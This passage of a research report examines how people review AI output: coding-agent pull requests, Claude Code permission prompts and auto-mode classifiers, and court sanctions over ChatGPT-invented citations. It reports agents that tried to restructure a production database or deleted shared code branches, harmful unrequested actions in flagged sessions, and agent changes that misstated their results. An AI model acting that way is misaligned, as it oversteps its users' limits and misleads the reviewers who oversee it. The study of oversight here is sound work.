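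Agarwal and colleagues remark that their result runs counter to the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how many requests get reviewed and the other concerns what happens during a review. Suppose a project receives 100 agent-written requests a month, of which ten are flawed. At first, people review half of the requests and catch 60% of the flaws in them, so they stop three. Later, they review 88% of the requests but catch only 40% of the flaws in them, so they stop about 3.5. The project is slightly better protected even though every reviewer has become worse at catching flaws. The extra reviews would fail to make up for that decline only if the catch rate fell below about 34%.

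New reviewers can also hide a decline. If people are most careful with their first few agent requests, and new projects and reviewers keep arriving, the average level of care can hold steady while each person becomes less careful. The studies also overlap by only about three months, and Yu and colleagues' data end just as review coverage began to rise.

### What reviewers say about agent code, and what they merge

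Reviewers' tone is another possible sign of lower vigilance. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a program to detect emotion in review comments from popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral, whether a human or an agent had written the code. Comments on human code more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise, while comments on agent code were more often neutral or joyful, but also more often sad.

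The researchers also measured duplication by comparing every new function (a reusable block of code) in a request with every function already in the project. They kept the highest similarity score for each request, where 1 would mean the closest possible match. The average was 0.287 for agent requests and 0.153 for human ones. Duplicate code causes trouble later because someone who fixes a bug in one copy may not know about the other.

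Huang and colleagues conclude that agent code looks plausible enough for reviewers to overlook the duplication. They may be right. The new function can look perfectly good, so to spot a duplicate the reviewer has to remember that the project already has one like it. Omissions in clinical notes are hard to spot for the same reason. But the duplication scores come from a single project, and the study didn't test whether the pleasant comments were about the duplicated code. People may also be less inclined to get angry with a program than with a colleague. GitHub tells its users that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agent code, which goes further than the evidence, because the study analysed the tone of comments and didn't measure how reviewers felt about approving.

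A more direct approach is to test code that people have merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup. Three helped less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover, though some of those differences may not matter in practice.

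So 12 of the 30 approvals went to changes that fell short of their main claim. A maintainer could have discovered this by running the program before and after the change, but a reliable measurement takes many repeated runs. Reading the code closely would often not have been enough. Rejected changes did worse, with only six of the 23 that Qi and colleagues managed to run living up to their claims. This weakly suggests that maintainers' decisions are somewhat informative about whether a change works as claimed, but the rejected changes were selected and tested differently.

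In their larger sample of 1,262 changes, the information may have come from the agent's record in the project. Maintainers merged 31–37% of changes from agents with little or no successful history there and 70% from those with the best record. Merged and rejected changes did not detectably differ in the problem they addressed, the tests they included or the measurements they reported. Kuhle's overloaded readers likewise rely on reputation when they can't check everything. Doing so may be sensible if an agent that has done well in a project tends to keep doing well there.

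Superficial review can also do little harm when there is little to catch. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes a codebase where every change used to need a person's approval. Of those approvals, 52% came without any comment and 18% came in under five minutes. Vercel then had an AI classifier sort changes by risk and let the low-risk ones merge without human review. Engineers later reversed none of the 671 changes that merged this way and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people still reviewed.

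Vercel concludes that mandatory review was "already theater". That may be right for low-risk changes, but a reviewer who approves a new shade of grey in two minutes, without comment, may have checked it properly. The comparison of reversal rates is also weak, because reversals are so rare that the true rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, 1.5 times the rate for reviewed ones. Engineers also presumably asked for a review when they were less sure of their work, and reversals miss any error that nobody has noticed yet. Vercel sells AI tools of this kind, but it does report a case that counts against human review of risky changes. The only change that caused an incident was a redirect that the classifier had marked as high-risk and that a person had reviewed and approved.

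### Permission prompts and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it will do before starting. The company takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve command prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

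The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who read plans and commands with equal care would still reject far more of the plans. A plan gives the user a lot to disagree with, and rejecting it may just mean asking for a different approach. A command to run the tests leaves little to disagree with and is nearly always fine.

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of prompts that are dangerous, which would show how often a careful user would reject a command. It does report that at Gusto, a payroll company, the auto mode classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions. If a typical session has 50 commands (an invented figure) and the classifier blocks one of them in each affected session, it blocks one command in 500, including false alarms. If one in 500 commands were actually dangerous, a reviewer who rejected exactly those would approve 99.8%.

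By that estimate, danger could explain only about one in 15 of the commands that real users reject, so they must usually have some other reason, such as seeing the agent take the wrong approach. The 97% figure is therefore very weak evidence about safety either way.

Other evidence suggests that users let dangerous commands through. Anthropic's paid testers, who had nothing at stake, refused only 13.6% of the planted ones. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade them for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The rate was 2.4% in sessions where the classifier decided what to approve. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain part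 of the gap, and because these sessions had been flagged, the 6.3% is far above the rate for ordinary use.

Many users have stopped seeing most of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Some 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic says the share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

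Here people have nothing to read, so there is no need to guess whether they are reading. This can still be a reasonable choice. An engineer who runs the agent in a disposable copy of a system has little to lose, but she risks more if she gives it access to the real one. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that tried to restructure a production database and another that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction.

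Standing rules also distort the approval rate, which counts only commands that still produce a prompt. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands and a rule covers 180 of them. The user sees 20 prompts and rejects 3% of those, or 0.6 on average. Her approval rate is 97%, the same as if she had no rule and rejected 3% of all 200 commands, but she has rejected only 0.3% of what the agent tried to do. So the rise from 93% to 97% can't be read as a decline in care. The mix of users and commands behind the two figures has probably changed too much.

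## Court cases on fabricated citations, and other investigated failures

Court cases about invented citations start from a known error, unlike the records of AI scribes and coding agents. The judge can order the people who signed the brief to explain what they checked, and their answers describe in unusual detail how an error can get past several people. But these answers can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because when a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, the court never hears about it.

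### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that lawyers file in US federal civil cases. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 sanctions order from a federal court in Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock explains that courts ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done before signing, so a lawyer's honest belief that the brief was correct is no defence.

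The rule requires an inquiry but doesn't explicitly require the signer to read every case. But the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in March 2026 that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has a similar Rule 11, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* that lawyers can't meet their duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

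An invented case is unusually clear evidence that a signer didn't meet this duty. A quick search for it in a legal database turns up nothing or a different case, so if the citation is still in the brief, either nobody looked it up properly or somebody ignored the result. The evidence is less clear in other fields. An unedited clinical note may have needed no edits, and an engineer may have read a pull request without leaving a record.

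A fabricated citation shows only that the lawyer didn't check whether the case exists. The lawyer may still have spent hours checking the facts. A brief that cites only real cases may also be unsound, because it may misdescribe them.

The first widely known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material, recounts that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking ChatGPT for the opinions was not a real check, because a program that had invented a case could also invent its text. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm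 $5,000 in total, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

### Three lawyers who left the check to each other

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), federal judge Anna Manasco of Alabama traced how two motions with five false citations between them passed through a team at Butler Snow, a large law firm. The team was defending the state's former prisons commissioner against a prisoner's lawsuit.

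William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not typically check citations his supervisors had added. The head of the practice group, William Lunsford, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes. He said he would have reviewed it in more detail if he had been the only reviewer.

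This is the same problem as with the clinic's doctor and pharmacist, where each reviewer skips a check because the other will probably do it. According to Lunsford, the team understood that whoever added a case would make sure it was right. That can be a sensible way to divide the work, but nobody checked whether Reeves had done his part.

The team members' trust in each other had probably done little harm before. Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the lawyers' filings since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. Its 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented cases. Five false citations against more than 2,400 sound ones is about one in 500. At that rate, a lawyer who looked nothing up would nearly always have avoided trouble, much like the foreclosure signers.

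The low error rate may have depended on where the citations came from. Lunsford said that when he or Reeves added a case, they usually took it from an earlier brief. Cranford didn't know that Reeves had taken these new citations from ChatGPT, a much less reliable source, and gave them the same light check as the old ones.

Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. She did so under the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, because Rule 11 does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence. She released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to check AI output. She also released two lawyers whose names appeared in the signature blocks. One had received the drafts but had not reviewed them. The other had known nothing about the motions, and Cranford had included her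 name by mistake. Each motion listed four lawyers, none of whom had checked the citations.

Butler Snow argued that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave the lawyers no credit for it. She was right as far as judging the sign-off goes, because the lawyers did not know that the cited cases were fake and so could not have relied on the real ones.

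### When a separate review fails too

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, had AI policies and a separate citation review process, but on 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion with invented and inaccurate citations in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy case. The opposing lawyers pointed out the errors, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

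Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes Sullivan & Cromwell's apology to the judge, in which partner Andrew Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" and that its citation review also missed the errors. The firm required two training modules, tracked who had completed them, and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything".

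The firm made roughly 40 corrections across several documents. These included wrong volume numbers, quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, and formatting errors in references to human rights reports, so the total is not a count of invented cases. Dietderich attributed some of the errors wholly or partly to people. Above the Law suggests that lawyers edit less strictly when AI has produced a text that looks finished. That may have happened here, but the review also missed ordinary human errors, so it may simply have been weak.

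The bad motion shows that a judge can't assume someone looked up the cases in a particular brief just because the firm has a policy, or even a second review. People outside the firm can't tell from one motion how often its review works, because they don't know how many errors it has caught.

Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee careful checking either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Richard Rollo, who signed the brief in Will's Delaware case, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, and left citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. When the other side pointed out fabricated quotations, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. It still cited a real decision about using company money for personal benefit to support an unrelated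 claim about fiduciaries' financial interests.

Looking up that decision would have shown only that it existed. Rollo or someone he supervised needed to read it and compare it with the sentence in the brief. The court fined Rollo $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney*.

### Local counsel

Out-of-state lawyers often need a court's permission to appear in a case, and many courts require them to work with a local lawyer. Under the Mississippi court's rules, the local lawyer remains responsible for the conduct of the case. But local lawyers may do little of the writing in briefs that carry their names.

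In *Withers*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides filed briefs with invented cases. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had written the briefs with the help of AI and had not checked the citations. One local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, had discussed her side's drafts with their author but had not reviewed the citations. The other local lawyer, Mark McClinton, had not known that his side was filing the briefs. He had previously let his colleague add his signature to documents he hadn't read, and she took this as standing permission. Aycock said the case showed the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

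She removed all four lawyers from the case. A Delaware federal magistrate judge was more lenient in November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but did not fine the local counsel among them. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, and he accepted responsibility for its errors.

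Two other courts reached different results. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania said a local lawyer had sworn to remain responsible for a visiting lawyer's filings. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports the outcome. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) covers the other case, in Oregon.

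| Court | Local lawyer's part | Penalty for the local lawyer | Penalty for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, November 2026 | Received the brief at the last minute | None | $3,000 sanctions |
| Pennsylvania, January 2026 | Swore to remain responsible for the visiting lawyer's filings | Must share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group | $4,000 |
| Mississippi, June 2026 | Let briefs go out under their names without reviewing them | $1,000 each and removal from the case | $2,500 and $3,500, removal, and a two-year ban from the court |
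| Oregon, March 2026 | Did not take a meaningful part in the case | 15% of $94,704 in costs and fees, or about $14,200 | $15,500, besides costs and fees |

The judges may have had good reasons for these differences, such as how openly each lawyer admitted the mistake. But a local lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline can't know whether signing it unread will cost him nothing or $14,200. If he refuses to sign until he has read it, the client may miss the deadline. The Delaware judge may have been fair to spare a lawyer in that position, but the lawyer's signature was no evidence that the citations were sound.

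### What the database can count

Charlotin's database had 116 cases on 25 May 2025, according to Willison (2025). It listed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. About three weeks later the total was 1,598, according to Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time*.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 of these cases in the US at the start of June and reported that about 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. Only the cases involving lawyers, roughly 420, are evidence about professional sign-off. People representing themselves also certify their filings under Rule 11, but they may not know how to look up a case or judge what it means.

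Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He can therefore count a case only if someone notices the error and a judge addresses it in a document that he finds. If the opposing lawyers never look up the citation, or the lawyer who cited it quietly corrects it, there may be no case to count.

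The database also can't give an error rate, because nobody counts how many briefs lawyers write with AI. The 420 cases would be about one in 240 if US lawyers had filed 100,000 such briefs, and about one in 24,000 if they had filed ten million. Either rate would include only the errors that a judge wrote about.

Invented cases are probably overrepresented in the database because they are easy to prove fake. A judge can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to show that a brief has distorted it. If AI tools get better at citing real cases, misdescriptions could make up more of the errors, and fewer of the errors might reach the database.

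Lawyers explain themselves in court while facing punishment, so their explanations also need some caution. Kathleen Wilson, one of the two out-of-state lawyers in *Withers*, said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake, without disclosing that they came from an AI tool. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

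### Have sanctions deterred lawyers?

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Manasco wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But the number of cases could rise even if sanctions were working well.

Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, and 1% contain an invented case. Judges discuss a fifth of those 100 briefs in writing, so the database gains 20 entries. The next year, lawyers file 100,000 such briefs. Fear of sanctions has halved the error rate to 0.5%, but judges and opponents have become better at spotting errors, so judges discuss two fifths of the 500 faulty briefs. The database gains 200 entries, ten times as many as the year before, although each brief is half as likely to contain an invented case.

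A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. AI tools might have improved, or judges might have stopped writing opinions about a familiar problem. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), an opinion piece by the lawyer Oliver Roberts, points out that no central body counts AI-related sanctions in US courts. He wants Congress to require such a count. A central count would help compare courts, but it wouldn't show how many AI-assisted briefs contained no invented cases.

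Repeat offenders provide more direct evidence, but only about their own behaviour. Wilson apologised to Aycock at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents with nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. She had not yet received a penalty in either case, so we know that a public hearing did not stop her, but not whether a fine would have. In April a Pennsylvania judge ordered another lawyer, Raja Rajan, to pay $5,000 for using invented citations. Rajan had already received a $2,500 penalty for similar conduct, according to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* (2026). There is no similar record of lawyers who started checking citations after reading about *Mata*.

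Small fines alone seem unlikely to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that looking up every case in a brief takes 40 minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $200, that 1% of AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case, and that half of those lead to a penalty. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 0.5% chance of being penalised, so the penalty would have to cost the lawyer at least $40,000 to make the check worthwhile on that ground alone. In the earlier AI cases that Manasco reviewed, most fines were between $500 and $5,000. Losing a client or a reputation could easily cost a partner at a large firm more than $40,000, and many lawyers would check anyway because they care about getting the law right.

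Courts often impose no fine. An earlier snapshot of Charlotin's database contains 18 entries about lawyers (not counting one prosecutor) for decisions dated 13 to 26 January 2026. Only two recorded a financial penalty. The others included warnings, referrals to licensing bodies and decisions still pending. One judge required a lawyer to swear with every filing that they had personally checked the citations.

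Some courts have since become harsher. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Harsher penalties give lawyers more reason to check before filing, but also to keep quiet about errors they find afterwards. In August, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his own AI errors, but warned him that future incidents might lead to sanctions.

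Researchers could test whether sanctions work by checking the citations in random samples of filings from before and after a court began imposing heavier sanctions, and comparing the results with those from similar courts that didn't. Morgan Lewis did this kind of citation checking for one team of lawyers. Random samples would include errors that no opponent or judge had noticed, so better detection in court would not distort the comparison.

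### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In some investigations outside the courts, the approval itself left a record. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, about a large US health insurer. The system it described, which did not use generative AI, compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna would accept for it and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches.

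ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

Time is usually a poor measure of scrutiny, but a very short time can rule scrutiny out. A doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone judge whether a test was medically necessary, and according to ProPublica, the doctors had not looked at the files earlier either. Even Jeffrey Stephan's foreclosure documents got 72 seconds each.

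Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients could still be left with the bill. Cigna's better argument is that a simple comparison of codes may not need a doctor. The 1.2-second reviews don't show how many denials were wrong, and the list may have been right about most of them. Even then, the doctor's approval added no assurance beyond what the list provided.

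### A government report with invented references

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged that some footnotes and references were wrong, and disclosed in a revised version that it had used a generative AI model.

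At least two organisations had approved the report before Rudge read it. Deloitte had delivered it as finished work, and the department had accepted and published it. Rudge immediately recognised that one cited work was invented because it was a book attributed to a colleague and he had never heard of it. Most officials at the department wouldn't have had that knowledge, but either organisation could have discovered that the works were invented by looking them up, for example in a library catalogue.

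The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. Butler Snow similarly argued that its legal points were correct anyway. The recommendations may well have been sound, but the report referred readers who wanted to check the evidence for them to books and papers that did not exist.

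## What signers say about their own checking

The lawyers in the sanctions cases explained their checking to a judge who could punish them, while surveys and interviews reach signers who aren't in trouble. These signers can describe things that a log of edits or merges can't show, such as what they meant to check, which shortcuts they took and why they stopped reading. But they can't reliably report what share of errors they catch, because signers usually don't know about the errors they miss.

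### Shortcuts that stand in for reading

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least once a week. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run.

The developers put much of their effort in before the agent had written anything. They told it what it must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. This preparation can reduce errors in the draft, but approval records don't include it. An engineer who spends an hour on the plan and two minutes on the resulting code may look careless in a merge log.

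When they reviewed the finished code, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Tests and skimming can provide limited scrutiny, since a test can expose a wrong result and a quick look can reveal a function that shouldn't be there. Reading the plan catches flaws in the plan, but not an agent's departures from it. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject isn't scrutiny. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Like Stein's office worker with the contract clause, this developer could read everything and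 still not recognise a mistake.

Another developer also read every line, but did so because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Several developers were happy to check prototypes much less. A single figure for how carefully someone reviews would therefore average over very different habits.

Some also said that when an agent fixes one problem, it may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. After three rounds of fixes, she may have read the whole change four times.

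Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. That may be a fair description of the developers' motives, but the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells coding agents. The researchers also chose heavy users at well-resourced firms. Less experienced developers may recognise fewer errors, and people who give agents longer tasks may need to watch them more closely.

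### What reviewers say they demand

Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Respondents answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by the same four researchers, describes identical recruitment and an identical sample, so it almost certainly reports the same survey and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

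The last two rows of the table come from *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and the others from Rahman and colleagues.

| Share of respondents who | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
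| Block the change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it anyway and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would probably accept a minor cleanup that passes its tests, without further explanation | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Would probably accept a reorganisation of the code on the same terms | 52.3% | 19.7% |

Overall, 64.9% of respondents trusted AI-written requests less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they needed more evidence to approve them. But they didn't report using more kinds of checks. For difficult logic, they ticked an average of 2.9 methods for AI code and 3.0 for human code. With AI code, they more often ran or inspected the tests (65% against 52%) or rewrote part of the code themselves (21% against 11%). They less often asked the person responsible for clarification (50% against 71%), perhaps because someone who submits an agent's code may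 be unable to explain it.

Only 24% of survey respondents named tests as their main reason for approving AI code, whereas the interviewed developers often approved it once the tests passed. The two groups' different roles may explain this. The interviewed developers were mostly checking work they had given to an agent themselves, and some had agreed on the tests with it in advance. The survey was about reviewing pull requests, where someone else has usually prompted the AI. Respondents may also have described how they would like to review, since the questions asked what they typically do rather than what they did with the last request they approved.

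The questionnaire probably exaggerated the contrast between human and AI code. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, with the human version always first, which encouraged respondents to adjust their second answer. For the last two rows of the table, the AI version also specified "human" explanation, so the researchers treat those gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. They also asked what makes AI-written requests harder to approve, which assumes that they are harder, but 30% of those who answered didn't describe them that way.

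The researchers recruited participants through open-source projects and LinkedIn, and people with strong opinions about AI code may have been more likely to respond. The answers are better evidence of what reviewers think they should do than of how often they do it.

### Reasons for not checking

Many reviewers say they have too much to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78% of respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

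Some also resent doing work that the submitter skipped. One wrote that the exchange feels unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour." Of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 57% described putting more time into a review when the contributor had visibly put in effort. This could mean that the least-checked drafts also get the least careful review. But 45% described switching to something like an audit when they saw little human work behind a request. These reviewers stopped teaching and explaining but still checked whether the code was safe to merge. Someone who leaves fewer friendly comments may therefore be mentoring less without checking less.

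Agarwal and colleagues looked for reasons in what practitioners write publicly, sampling 1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles about code review. A language model labelled the claims in these texts, and the researchers then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

In the model, review gets shallower when reviewers have more code to get through, because they skim and grow tired. It also gets shallower when clean, professional-looking code puts them at ease, although scepticism about AI can counteract this. The model also contains a feedback loop that the theories of attention and incentives leave out. People learn a codebase partly by reviewing it carefully, so those who skim now will understand less of it later. In the signer's calculation, this lowers d, the chance that her check finds an error, and gives her even less reason to check.

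Practitioners disagreed about the direction of three of the 67 links. Two are the effects of automated review on code quality and on code security. Some writers report that automated review catches real defects, while others say it misses serious ones and raises false alarms. Both could be right, because a tool can be good at finding one kind of error and poor at another. The third is the effect of a formal review policy on how long changes wait. Agarwal and colleagues think requiring a person's approval for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for risky changes can reduce delay.

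The other 64 links are claims that practitioners made and the researchers found plausible enough to include, not established facts, and the model includes no estimate of how strong any of them is. The researchers acknowledge that vocal early adopters and vendors are overrepresented, and that AI may have written some of the documents. Their search deliberately included companies that sell AI review tools, which have a commercial reason to say that human reviewers can't keep up.

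Office workers give similar reasons. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people through the online platform Prolific and collected 936 examples of tasks for which they had used AI at work. Some respondents hadn't thought about checking, particularly in routine or low-stakes tasks. Others had no time, didn't see checking as part of their job, or didn't know the subject well enough to improve the AI's answer.

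For each task, the survey asked respondents whether they had thought critically, and whether six kinds of mental activity, such as analysing or evaluating ideas, took more or less effort than without AI. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task.

Lee and colleagues measured how much thinking people believed they had done, not whether the AI's output was wrong or whether anyone noticed, so their results aren't evidence that confident users miss more errors. Some of the confident users may also have had good reason to check less.

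Every respondent used AI tools at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). The sample therefore leaves out people who distrusted the tools enough to stop using them.

### Using a scribe without trusting it

*AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* (Marquis, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of doctors in four US emergency departments who had used an AI scribe for several months. The doctors' group had bought 16 licences and allocated them by lottery among doctors who wanted one. Fourteen of the 16 doctors responded.

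Six of the 14 doctors (42.9%) said they could trust the AI scribe's notes to be accurate. With so few doctors, the share among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%. Eight of the 14 had also worked with human scribes, and six of those eight trusted the human scribes' notes. This suggests that doctors trust the AI less, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Ten of the 14 preferred the AI scribe to writing notes on their own. Only six trusted its accuracy, so at least four preferred it without saying they trusted it. This can be sensible, because correcting a flawed draft may be quicker than writing one from scratch. But it means a doctor's willingness to use a scribe isn't evidence that she trusts its drafts.

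The published results include no figures on how thoroughly the doctors checked their notes, but some doctors commented on reviewing and editing them. One liked the tool but warned that notes still needed review and minor corrections. Another didn't trust it and edited heavily. A third said that for most emergency patients the tool wrote a "lousy history" that took a long time to fix, unless the doctor only wanted to fill in a blank for billing. A doctor who sees the note as a billing form may sign a draft that she would correct if she expected a colleague to use it to treat the patient.

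There is some evidence that emergency doctors act on their distrust. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison by Morey and colleagues covering 710 visits. Doctors typed more of the note themselves and spent longer in the notes section of the record when they had an AI scribe than when they had a human one. They may have been correcting errors or filling in parts that the AI handles badly. In the survey by Marquis and colleagues, only three of 13 doctors found the AI helpful for recording the physical examination.

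In the interviews for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one intensive care doctor thought that AI notes might be more accurate than current ones if a doctor reviewed them. Another would use a scribe only if its summaries needed minimal editing. Good drafts could satisfy both doctors. If the drafts aren't good, the accuracy the first doctor hopes for depends on editing that the second doesn't want to do.

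### General distrust and the draft at hand

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code, but the evidence from GitHub records is less clear. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing about the same share of each, and reviewers who handled many agent requests approved more of them over time. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies that disagree on whether maintainers accept agents' requests more or less often than people's. Rahman and colleagues recruited many of their survey respondents through GitHub, but the survey was anonymous, so they couldn't compare respondents' answers with the reviews those respondents had done.

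A careful reviewer who expects more flaws in agents' code will still approve most of it if most of it is sound, so high approval rates don't by themselves contradict distrust. People in experiments caught only a small share of errors, which is harder to reconcile with the standards reviewers say they apply, although most of those people weren't software reviewers.

One explanation is that people misjudge their own checking. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code, not reviewing someone else's, but a reviewer could be overconfident in the same way. The developer who read every line of code in an unfamiliar language may sincerely have counted that as a review.

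Another is that people judge their checking accurately but don't apply their general distrust of AI to the draft in front of them. A reviewer may believe that AI code is unreliable and still find nothing suspicious in a particular function. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the change as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. The Greek teachers rated a colleague as more able than the AI grading system, yet deferred slightly more to the AI's harsh grades.

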